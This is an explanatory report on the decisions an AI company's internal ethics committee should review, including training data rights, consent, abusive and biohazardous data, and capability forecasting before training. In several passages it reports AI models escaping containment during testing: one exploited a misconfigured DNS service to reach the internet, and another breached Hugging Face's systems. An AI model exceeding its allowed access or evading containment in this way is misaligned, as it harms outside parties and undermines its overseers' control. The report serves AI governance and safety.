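# What an ethics committee inside an AI company should review: training data, dangerous capabilities, releases and research

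## What is an ethics committee inside an AI company?

An ethics committee inside an AI company is a standing group that reviews the company's decisions for harm to other people. Companies use different names for it. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group and a Safety and Security Committee, and DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) set up an Institutional Review Committee. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) prefer the term "ethics board", which they define as a "collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". That definition also covers groups that only draft principles. The narrower definition above is more useful here because this report is about which decisions a committee should review.

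An AI company's ethics committee exists to protect people who have no say in the company's choices, many of whom have never used its products. A model that substantially helps someone build a biological weapon endangers everyone the weapon could reach. Developers call this kind of ability a dangerous capability. Some publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how they test for dangerous capabilities and how they respond to the results.

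### The life of a model

A company first collects text, computer code, images and sometimes records of how customers use its products. It then fits a model to this data in a training run, a continuous process that can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Later runs often use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and the training software adjusts it according to a score. Staff test the model during and after training. If the results satisfy them, the company's employees start using the model, which is called internal deployment, and then the company releases it to customers. Researchers may publish papers about their methods at any point.

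OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides this path into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. It has no separate stage for collecting data, although decisions are easiest to reverse at that point. Before training, a company can drop a doubtful dataset and lose little more than the price of collecting it. Once a model has learned from the data, removing its influence generally requires a new training run. "Unlearning", which aims to erase specific knowledge from a finished model, is a partial remedy. OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists it among possible safeguards but warns that many techniques on the list need further research.

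A company can stop a training run in seconds, but the delay that follows can last days or weeks. OpenAI has built a control system that can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's safety policy. On 20 September 2026, a model in training exploited a misconfigured DNS service (DNS translates website names into network addresses) and gained limited internet access from a network meant to have none. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. A month earlier, it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning training and kept its largest planned run on hold, as The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Halting a run midway loses time, as holding it back would have, but it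 also comes after outsiders have borne whatever risk the model posed. Safeguards that a company adds late also use computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

A model can cause harm during testing, before anyone outside the company has access to it. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The Free Press Journal describes other incidents in which models from leading developers got past safeguards during tests. A committee that first learns of a model when testing ends would have been too late to help prevent these incidents.

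Once the model is deployed internally, employees can connect it to the internet, the company's message channels and its source code. The company can withdraw the model from its staff at any time, but it cannot take back data that the model has already sent to the wrong place.

How far a company can reverse a release depends on its form. If customers send requests to a model that runs on the company's own computers, the company can check who they are and cut them off. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone can keep a copy. A cautious company can choose a staged release, widening access in steps as long as no serious misuse appears. Schuett and colleagues credit OpenAI with coining the term when it released GPT-2, an early language model. Publishing research is even harder to undo, because readers still know a method after the paper is retracted. A paper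 that describes a method useful to attackers is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information.

Early decisions are easy to change, but the people making them know little about what the model will be able to do. By release they have plenty of evidence, but the company has already spent the money and may have promised customers a date. A review in the middle of training is one way to ease this problem. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any RL run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the activity is safe enough. OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration and concedes that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as in aviation or nuclear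 power.

### How it differs from other parts of the company

The board of directors is legally responsible for the company and can appoint and dismiss its chief executive. It considers finance, strategy and much else, whereas an ethics committee considers harm. The two overlap when directors form a safety committee from among themselves. For example, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the operating company, OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time.

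A legal or privacy department asks what the law permits and what the company has to report. OpenAI's lawyers, for example, oversee updates to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules. But a lawful release can still do great harm. When OpenAI (2026) announced that document in May, it wrote that its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond current legal requirements. Somebody has to oversee those additional practices, and a legal department has no particular reason to do it.

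Safety researchers design and run the tests and write up the results that an ethics committee reviews. Without them, the committee would have little to review. Because the committee depends on these researchers, the two are easy to confuse when a company reorganises. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI disputes the report and says that the team remains. The dispute concerns the people who do the assessments, not the Safety Advisory Group, which is a separate body.

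An institutional review board (IRB), common in universities and hospitals, must approve research on human subjects before it starts, to protect the people who take part. An AI model can harm people who weren't part of any study, so Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could act as an IRB that considers safety and ethics more broadly.

Outside assessors are newer. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the evaluation, the assessors may see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers. They investigate and report their findings, which a committee could use, but someone inside the company still has to decide what to do about them.

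### Six possible responsibilities

Schuett and colleagues list six things that an ethics board could do to reduce risk. A single board may do several of them, and the list is not meant to be complete.

An ethics committee's first role is to advise the board of directors, which remains free to ignore the advice. Many directors work part-time and depend on what management tells them, so they need an independent ally inside the company. The committee could warn them about a research agenda that advances capabilities faster than safety, a commercial plan that gives staff an incentive to cut corners, or a new investor who cares mostly about profit.

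Overseeing releases and publications involves the board more directly in individual decisions. The board can write general rules on staged release or information hazards. It can also review a particular model or paper, check someone else's review, or commission one from outside. Schuett and colleagues consider the decision to release or publish one of the most important points at which governance can reduce risk.

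A board can get involved earlier by contributing to risk assessments. Its members might point out hazards missing from the company's list, question the company's estimates of likelihood and severity, try to get past a safety filter themselves, or pay outsiders to attack the model. The board could also review risk management more generally, checking whether the company's procedures work in practice as well as on paper. Internal auditors usually do this, and a part-time ethics board may lack the time and expertise.

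The board could also interpret the company's ethical principles. Google's principles, for example, included "be socially beneficial", and a board might conclude that releasing an easily misused model would violate that principle. Its conclusion will influence the company only if the company takes its principles seriously and doesn't use them mainly for publicity.

Finally, the board could take reports from whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues imagine an engineer who finds a severe safety flaw and whose research lead threatens to fire them for speaking up. The engineer could go to the ethics board, which could take the case to the directors without the information leaving the company. Schuett and colleagues think this role is very promising but say it could easily make things worse. They say it works only if employees trust the board and at least one member has experience with such cases.

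The list covers little of the early stages of a model's development. It has an entry for releases and publications but none for collecting data or starting a training run. Some of the other responsibilities could extend to those decisions. For instance, a board that interprets principles might be asked about a new research project, and Schuett and colleagues add in their conclusion that an ethics board could coordinate the response when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. But the 2026 incidents involved models that were still being trained or tested, so a committee that concentrated on releases would have dealt with them only after they happened.

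### An extra layer of defence

Schuett and colleagues claim that other parts of a company already carry out all six of an ethics board's responsibilities. Directors oversee risk, auditors check procedures and safety teams assess models. Most ethics boards support, complement or duplicate that work. The case for having one anyway is defence in depth, which means using several imperfect protections so that one may catch what another has missed. Schuett and colleagues accept that duplication makes a company less efficient but think it is justified when the stakes are high.

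The argument for adding a committee depends on the layers of review failing for different reasons. Suppose a company's safety team misses one dangerous flaw in ten. If a committee also misses one in ten, for unrelated reasons, about one flaw in a hundred gets past both. If the committee reads only the safety team's own report, it will tend to miss the same flaws, and close to one in ten will still get past both.

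The committee's sources of information therefore matter a great deal. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company might withhold facts from its ethics board, deliberately or not, or bury them in long documents, and they advise boards to cross-check several sources. They also worry that having a board could make the safety team less thorough, because the team expects the board to catch mistakes. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence it reviews, which gives it modest protection against shared blind spots.

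The claim that an ethics board has no function of its own best fits a company that already has all the other oversight functions. Schuett and colleagues themselves say that where a company has no internal audit, an ethics board that reviews risk management could add significant value. In a young company with a strong research staff and few controls, the committee may be the only body doing some of this work.

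### Committees at the large AI companies

OpenAI has two committees at different levels. One, the Safety Advisory Group, consists of company leaders from several departments, whom top management appoints for one-year terms. It makes recommendations to the chief executive or a delegate, who decides. Its scope is narrow because the framework it works under tracks only three kinds of dangerous capability (biological and chemical, cyber, and the ability to speed up AI research itself). The framework sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A dispute about training on private messages would fall well outside that scope. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but in November it still described the group as taking part in reviews.

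The Safety and Security Committee sits above it. In September 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that the committee had gained authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who at the time directed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Fortune (2025), he has no seat on the board of OpenAI Group but may attend all its meetings, and the committee had four members in November 2025. The OpenAI Foundation has since announced that Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, has joined the committee. The extent of the committee's authority is disputed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, writes that it "supposedly" has an effective right of approval over the company's actions.

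A group with an impressive name may advise a company without having the power to review its work. In December 2025 OpenAI announced plans for a "Frontier Risk Council", which Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, described as an advisory group that would bring experienced security practitioners into close contact with the company's teams.

The table's entries for Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta are based on what Schuett and colleagues described in 2023. They may be out of date, since senior management can disband an internal board at will. Schuett and colleagues give no example of an ethics board at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Unlike the others, Meta's Oversight Board is outside the company, and it rules on Facebook and Instagram posts, not on whether to train or release a model.

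| Body | Who sits on it | What it reviews | Advises or decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group (2025–2026) | Company leaders whom top management appoints | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Advises |
| OpenAI Foundation: Safety and Security Committee (2026) | Kolter (chair), Christiano and other Foundation directors | Safety and security practices across OpenAI | Can delay a launch |
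| Microsoft: AETHER Committee (2023) | 20 members | Challenges and opportunities of AI | Advises |
| Google DeepMind: Institutional Review Committee (2023) | Apparently employees with other main jobs | Human rights policy; had a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | No legally binding decisions |
| Meta: Oversight Board (2023) | 22 members from outside the company | Content on Facebook and Instagram | Decides on content |

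## Which training data should the committee review?

A company that wants to train a model on a dataset should ask whether it obtained the data lawfully, whether the people in the data agreed to this use or could at least have expected it, whether the data contains abusive material, and whether a model could learn a dangerous capability from it. A dataset can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a company may hold a valid licence for laboratory results that would help someone make a virus more infectious.

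Most large companies already employ people who answer parts of these questions. Lawyers read licences, privacy officers check notices to users, and security staff scan files and control access to them. That leaves the committee to judge cases where the law is unsettled, or where a lawful decision would harm people outside the company.

### Did the company obtain it lawfully?

Lawyers check who owns the material, what licence covers it and whether an exception to copyright applies. In the United States the most important exception is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts consider several factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Meta and Anthropic both collected pirated books before any court had decided how fair use applies to training a language model.

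Meta wanted books to train its Llama models because they are long, consistent and well written. Judge Vince Chhabria's ruling in Kadrey v. Meta, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), describes how Meta obtained them. In October 2022 Meta downloaded Library Genesis (LibGen), a "shadow library" that gives away books, including copyrighted ones. It planned to test whether such books improved the model and license them if they did. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But individual authors, not publishers, generally held the necessary rights, and only one publisher named a price. In spring 2023, after the question was escalated to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the copies it already had. It then confirmed that LibGen contained most of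 the works it could have licensed from certain publishers, and gave up on licensing.

Meta had downloaded the books for a test and then used them as training data. An ethics committee could have attached a condition to the test in 2022, such as deleting the files if the licence talks failed. By the following spring, Meta already had the books, and licensing them was slow and expensive.

It is still unclear who made the decision. Chhabria recorded the escalation to Zuckerberg but did not write that Zuckerberg approved the use. The writers suing Meta allege that he did, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Approved AI Training on Pirated Books, Filings Say* (2025). Who approved the download method is also unclear. Meta used BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that can upload pieces of a file to strangers while the user is still downloading it. Meta told the court that it could not identify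 anyone who had "formally" approved this, because engineering teams had made technical choices by consensus, according to Infobae's *Un juez obligó a Meta a revelar qué ejecutivos aprobaron piratear libros* (2026). Yet an internal log records a decision, made before one download, to avoid torrents because sharing the content outward would not be legally acceptable.

On 19 October 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson rejected Meta's answer about who decided to download LibGen and ordered the company to name everyone who took part, including in group decisions. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026), the order covers whoever approved the acquisition at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. A company that required staff to refer such decisions for review would already have had a record of those names.

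Chhabria ruled narrowly for Meta on the training itself. The thirteen authors had presented no evidence that Llama's output would flood the market for their books, the argument he considered most likely to win. He added that training on protected works without permission will be illegal in many circumstances. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports that the authors are still suing Meta over the uploading, and that in March 2026 the court let them add a claim that Meta contributed to other people's infringement.

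At Anthropic, the people who decided to take pirated books were the people who wanted to use them. Judge William Alsup described what happened in the same court's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), in Bartz v. Anthropic. In early 2021 Ben Mann, a co-founder, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew were pirated, and in June he took at least five million more copies from LibGen. Anthropic added at least two million from another pirate library in July 2022. Alsup found that the company could have bought books but preferred to avoid what Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called a "legal/practice/business slog". When the last of these collections appeared, Mann wrote "just in time!" and a colleague answered "zlibrary my beloved", according to the court's *Order on Class Certification* (2025).

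Anthropic later became less keen to train on pirated books, for legal reasons, but kept the files. Its models performed worse without those books. In 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. He wrote to major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse, and instead bought millions of printed books to scan, many of them second-hand. This cost many millions of dollars, but it shows that there was a lawful way to get books for training.

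Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning books Anthropic had bought were fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the agreement in July 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that several appeals have followed. The settlement covers past copying of the listed works and leaves authors free to sue over a model's output. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, except where it has a duty to preserve them as evidence. According to National Law Review, Anthropic told the court it had trained no commercially released model on the two collections in the settlement. The statement matters because Alsup had found that engineers used parts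 of them to train models, and destroying the files would not change those models.

Better legal advice might not have changed either decision. Meta says that its data from Anna's Archive, a compilation of shadow libraries, passed an internal legal review. A lawyer can estimate the chance of losing in court and the likely cost, but a company that expects enormous revenue may choose to pay. Meta estimated its generative AI revenue at $460 billion to $1.4 trillion over ten years. An ethics committee would instead have to ask whether it is fair to take books from people who might have sold them. Every author in the Kadrey case was open to licensing, and Meta approached none of them.

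Companies have one reason to keep such questions away from a committee, which is that its minutes could become evidence. Meta has successfully claimed attorney-client privilege over some internal messages about the legality of torrenting, and a committee that discusses ethics could not count on the same protection.

### Did the people in it agree, or could they expect this use?

Privacy officers check that the company has a legal basis for using personal data, that its notices describe the use, and that it deletes data when it promised to. A company can satisfy these checks by rewriting its terms, so the committee should ask whether users would be surprised by what they had accepted.

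Until August 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumers' conversations with Claude by default. That month, in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), it asked people on its free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether it could train on their new and resumed chats, including coding sessions. If they agree, Anthropic keeps those chats for up to five years. Otherwise it normally keeps them for 30 days. The change did not apply to its business, government and education services or to developers who use Claude through its programming interface. Existing users saw a prominent button for accepting the new terms and, below it, a smaller switch for allowing training that was on by default.

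The change is defensible, because real conversations show a developer where its model fails, and users had several weeks to decide and could change their minds afterwards. The preset switch is harder to defend, because people who clicked through in a hurry count as having agreed. A committee could have asked for the switch to start at "off". It could also have asked staff to interview a few dozen users after they clicked, to find out what they thought they had chosen.

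Even an informed user can't consent for other people. Someone who asks Claude how to help a sister with an eating disorder has disclosed the sister's illness, but the sister is never asked whether the conversation can be used for training. Software can remove names, but a distinctive story may still identify her. The committee might exclude conversations on sensitive topics altogether, whatever the user chose.

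### Does it contain abusive material?

Safety staff check images against lists of known child sexual abuse material by comparing hashes, short signatures that software computes from each file, so nobody has to look at the pictures. The committee has nothing to debate here, because possessing the material is a crime. Staff should isolate and report it at once.

The committee can make sure the company checks training data for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) before using it. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He found 3,226 suspected entries in LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. By then, developers had been training image generators on parts of the list for more than a year.

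Lawful but cruel material calls for more judgement. A company might want to remove harassment and racist abuse from its data, but a model may need examples to recognise them. Crude filters also discard innocent text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined C4, a widely used collection of web pages from which Google had removed every page containing a word on a blocklist, and found that the blocklist disproportionately removed text from and about minorities. The committee can decide whether the company should prefer to keep some abuse or lose some innocent text. It should also ask who will label the examples, because reading abuse all day can harm the contractors who do it.

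### Could a model learn a dangerous capability from it?

Security staff can restrict access to hazardous files and specialists can recognise them, but neither group is well placed to decide how much useful knowledge to leave out of a model for safety. Biology provides the clearest examples, because the same data can help someone design a vaccine or start a pandemic.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what a model could learn from it. Most data would stay at the lowest level, with no restrictions.

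| Level | What a model could learn | Example | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | Most biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Viral genome sequences | Managed, with logs of who used what |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics change hosts, persist or escape detection | Measurements of which species a virus can infect | Accredited users |
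| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence and immune evasion in viruses likely to infect humans | Sequences annotated with their measured effects | Approval of the use |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Data on variants shown to spread better | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, researchers would run their code in a secure computing environment instead of taking the data away. The restrictions would apply only to new data, since existing data has already spread. Governments would lift them for a pathogen causing a significant outbreak. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules. A project's lead scientist would classify its data before collecting it, a local committee would check the classification within a guaranteed time, and the scientist could appeal.

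The proposal assumes that models need data about function, such as measurements of how a mutation affects transmission. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If larger models do this well, the levels will need revision.

Early evidence suggests that excluding data works to some extent. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, performed noticeably worse on benchmarks about viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. Evo 2, which models genomes, did poorly at predicting the fitness of human viruses after its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. But members of Bloomfield's group then trained Evo 2 further on human-infecting viruses, and it became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and which variants of SARS-CoV-2 would escape immunity. Anyone with the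 model's weights and the missing data could try the same.

Even with viruses removed from its training data, ESM3 reconstructed known hazardous proteins in a large fraction of attempts when testers gave it part of their sequence and structure, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Removing viruses is therefore not proof of safety. However, the result does not show that the model would help a beginner, because the testers had to know something about the proteins already.

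In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of filtering on language models. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to biological threats removed. To filter the data, they flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms, then used a small language model to decide which of those to remove. This took less than 1% of the computing power of training. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of biological threats, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

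They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. The models substantially resisted this, whereas earlier methods, which train a finished model to refuse or forget, had usually failed within a few dozen steps. Filtering is therefore most attractive to a company that plans to publish its weights and so can't rely on blocking users later.

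The experiments used models that are small by current standards and measured their knowledge with exam questions, which are only a proxy for what a person could do in a laboratory with a model's help. A filtered model could also use dangerous information if the prompt contained it, for example in results from a search tool. A company that offers its model with web access will therefore gain less from filtering.

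A committee has to make this decision before training, based on a forecast of what the model will be able to do. It might approve a general model trained without the hazardous data and a second model, trained with it, for vetted virologists. Bloomfield and colleagues consider it "likely inappropriate" for companies to regulate such choices entirely by themselves, and note that IRB members regularly have to weigh the pros and cons of studies far outside their expertise. A company committee should at least classify hazardous data by a written standard from outside the company, and use its own judgement only for cases the standard leaves open.

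### How a company clears a dataset

IBM's report on its language models, *Granite Foundation Models* (2023), describes how the company clears training data. A team that wants to add a dataset to the training collection must first submit a request. In it, the team describes the data and states its owner, intended use, licence and any restrictions, who would have access to it, and whether it contains personal information. Reviewers then examine the request from technical, business and governance perspectives.

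If the reviewers approve a dataset, staff acquire it and begin processing. Software extracts the text, removes duplicates and identifies the language. It also scores documents for quality and for hate, abuse and profanity, and marks pages from blocklisted websites. Engineers use these scores and marks to filter the collection before converting it into tokens for training. For the first Granite models, this process reduced 6.48 terabytes of raw data to 2.07. Much of that reduction came from removing duplicates and poor text, so it is weak evidence of how strict the reviewers were.

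IBM designed the procedure mainly around rights, privacy, abuse and quality. A company that trains more capable models would need to add a check for dangerous capabilities, ideally on the request form. Teams also state on the form how they intend to use the data. This could have exposed the change at Meta, because a team cleared to use LibGen for a test would have needed new clearance to train on it.

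Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that put a new general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. They have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market. In the European Commission's template, companies give the kinds and approximate amounts of data, name large public datasets, and state whether they used licensed material, their own users' data or synthetic data. If a company collected web pages itself, it must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. All companies must also describe how they respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content.

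The summary does not list individual works, so an author can't use it to find out whether a company copied a particular book. It also comes too late to affect training, because it is published when the model goes on the market. A committee could make the summary more useful by asking for a draft before training begins. Any source that the team would be reluctant to name in public deserves closer review.

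### Can anyone review data at web scale?

A critic could reply that modern training datasets are too large for a committee to read. About two thirds of the data for Llama 1 and 2 came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's huge archive of web pages. Those pages have millions of authors, whose expectations and rights differ. Clearing each site would take so long that no model would ever start training, and approving the whole archive in one vote would be meaningless.

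A committee can't review every page or site, but it can review sources and filters. Chhabria lists only seven sources of data for the first two Llama models, including Wikipedia, Common Crawl and Books3. Someone reading that list could have asked where the books in Books3 came from. LibGen was also a single source, and a small number of people chose it. The worst decisions at issue in both lawsuits were easy to see at the level of sources.

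For a web crawl, the committee would examine the filters. Suppose a crawl contains 200,000 documents with hazardous biological detail and the filter catches 99% of them. Engineers can investigate whether the remaining 2,000 are enough for a model to learn from by comparing small models trained with and without the material. Bloomfield and colleagues call for this kind of experiment. The committee would then approve an error rate, ask for tests on random samples, and review the filter again when it or the source changes.

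Filtering works better for abuse and dangerous capabilities than for consent. A filter can recognise a description of a virus, but it can't identify which of a million forum members would object to their posts being used for training. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away, but they may not want the same thing as the people who wrote the posts. For web data, the committee will probably have to settle for excluding places where people clearly expected privacy, and accept that some authors will still feel wronged.

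### One dataset, four questions

Suppose a data broker offers an AI company the archive of BenchTalk, a forum for biologists that closed in 2019. The archive contains 40 million public posts, six million private messages and a folder of attachments. The research team wants it because the forum's members explained laboratory work patiently and corrected one another's mistakes.

The company's lawyers find that the broker bought the archive from the bankrupt owner, and that the members had licensed their posts to the owner for "operating and improving the service". They think the company could defend training on the posts. But the attachments include thousands of scanned textbooks, and the broker can't show that anyone had permission to share them. The committee tells the team to leave the attachments with the broker, because a copy taken "for evaluation" may be hard to give up later.

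Members wrote the public posts for strangers to read, although they could not have had a language model in mind in 2009. The committee accepts these posts if engineers remove names and former members get a working address for objections. It refuses the private messages because some discuss illnesses and disputes with supervisors, and the licence does not change the writers' expectation of privacy.

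Safety staff find no illegal images in the posts, but one board contains years of harassment aimed at a few named women. The team wants to use it to train a harassment classifier. The committee allows a small sample with the names removed, for the classifier only, and keeps the rest out of the language model.

An outside virologist then reads a sample from the board on respiratory viruses. Most of it is textbook material, but several hundred threads contain unpublished measurements of how particular mutations affected transmission in animals, which would fall under BDL-3 or higher. The company plans to publish the model's weights, and if a filter missed a few threads, it could not correct the mistake afterward. The committee therefore excludes the entire board. The team loses some good explanations of virology and keeps about 37 million posts.

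## What should it decide before a model is trained?

Once a company has chosen its data, it has to decide whether to start the training run and what precautions to take. The committee should ask whether the finished model might have a dangerous capability and, if so, whether the company could contain it. The committee can't test the model before training, so it has to rely on a forecast.

### Why a review at release can come too late

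If a committee first sees a model a week before its planned release and refuses to approve it, customers never get the model, but its weights are still on the company's computers. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters and monitoring, and the company can't get the copy back. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frontier safety frameworks of twelve companies and found that eleven promised measures to protect model weights.

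Refusing a release also doesn't stop employees from using the model. They may already rely on it to write code and run experiments, and a company has little reason to take away a useful tool.

Testing can cause harm too, as the Hugging Face breach showed. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the breach was one of at least three escapes by OpenAI's test agents in three weeks. OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards for those tests, so the escapes are weak evidence of what a released model would do. But a company has to run such tests to learn what its model can do, so it needs secure test environments before testing begins.

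Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers should make deliberate decisions about training as well as deployment. Before a large training run, staff would test earlier models and smaller experimental ones to predict what the large model will do. If they saw worrying signs, the company could postpone the run, change the data or the training method, or proceed more slowly with more frequent tests. The proposal works only if smaller models give some warning, so the tests would miss an ability that appears only in the largest model.

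*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts from AI companies, universities and civil society on 50 proposed practices. A large majority agreed that companies should assess risks before training powerful models, and 98% wanted an assessment before deployment. The researchers chose whom to invite, and 51 of the 92 people invited replied, so the survey is a poor guide to opinion in the wider field. Respondents could also favour an assessment without wanting anyone to have the power to stop a training run.

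### How a company forecasts capabilities

Forecasters often start with the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token of a text. Loss tends to fall smoothly as a company spends more computing power, or compute, on training. Researchers describe the curve with an equation such as

L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the compute, and E is the loss that would remain however much compute the company used. They estimate E, a and b from small models and then extend the curve to the large one. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described predicting GPT-4's final loss accurately from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

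Perplexity expresses the same quantity on a different scale. A model with a perplexity of eight is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as a basis for industry-wide limits on AI capabilities, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report citing TechCrunch.

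A committee needs to know more specific things, such as whether the model could help a beginner make a pathogen. Forecasters therefore take a second step and use existing models to estimate how scores on a relevant test change as loss falls. This step is much less reliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that scores followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases, and that minor changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

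Some of the errors also tend to underestimate what a model will be able to do. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted how well AI agents would do at programming, cybersecurity and AI research, but warned that their forecasts might be too low because they had left out recent gains from letting models do more computation while answering. Users also find better prompts and tools after a model is finished. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, suggest adding a margin for about a year of such improvements.

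OpenAI made an error of this kind in 2026. It was not monitoring the model that breached Hugging Face, and Constantin reported that Pachocki said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The poor forecast therefore also left OpenAI without a safeguard that might have limited the damage.

Once a training run has started, staff can test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. Forecasting from a half-trained model requires less extrapolation than forecasting from a tiny experimental one, but an ability can still appear between checkpoints. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* gives the example of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in a prompt, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. The assessment therefore says that a model's risks could conceivably change over a threefold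 increase or less.

OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentary. If compute grows 64-fold over a series of models, that rule requires six rounds of tests, while testing at every fourfold increase requires three. More frequent tests cost more, but they make it less likely that a dangerous capability will develop unnoticed between tests.

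### Why the committee should review the error

Suppose a company scores its models' skill at cyberattacks from 0 to 100. It has set its capability threshold at 60 and forecasts that the next model will score 50. If the forecast has a standard error of 8 points and its errors are normally distributed, the threshold is 1.25 standard errors above the forecast (10 ÷ 8), and the model has about an 11% chance of crossing it. If the standard error is 4 points, the threshold is 2.5 standard errors away and the chance falls to about 0.6%.

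The two forecasts have the same central estimate, but under one of them the model's score is about 17 times as likely to exceed the threshold. The committee therefore needs to see how the team estimated the error. The best evidence is a record of the forecasts the team made before earlier training runs, alongside the scores those models got. A curve that fits old results closely is less convincing, because researchers may have tried several curves and kept the best.

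The committee should also check whether the team's forecasts are biased. If they are usually five points too low, a forecast of 50 means an expected score of 55, and even a standard error of 4 gives an 11% chance of crossing the threshold. The risk also grows with the number of runs. If a company starts ten runs, each with an independent 11% chance of crossing, the chance that at least one will cross is about two in three.

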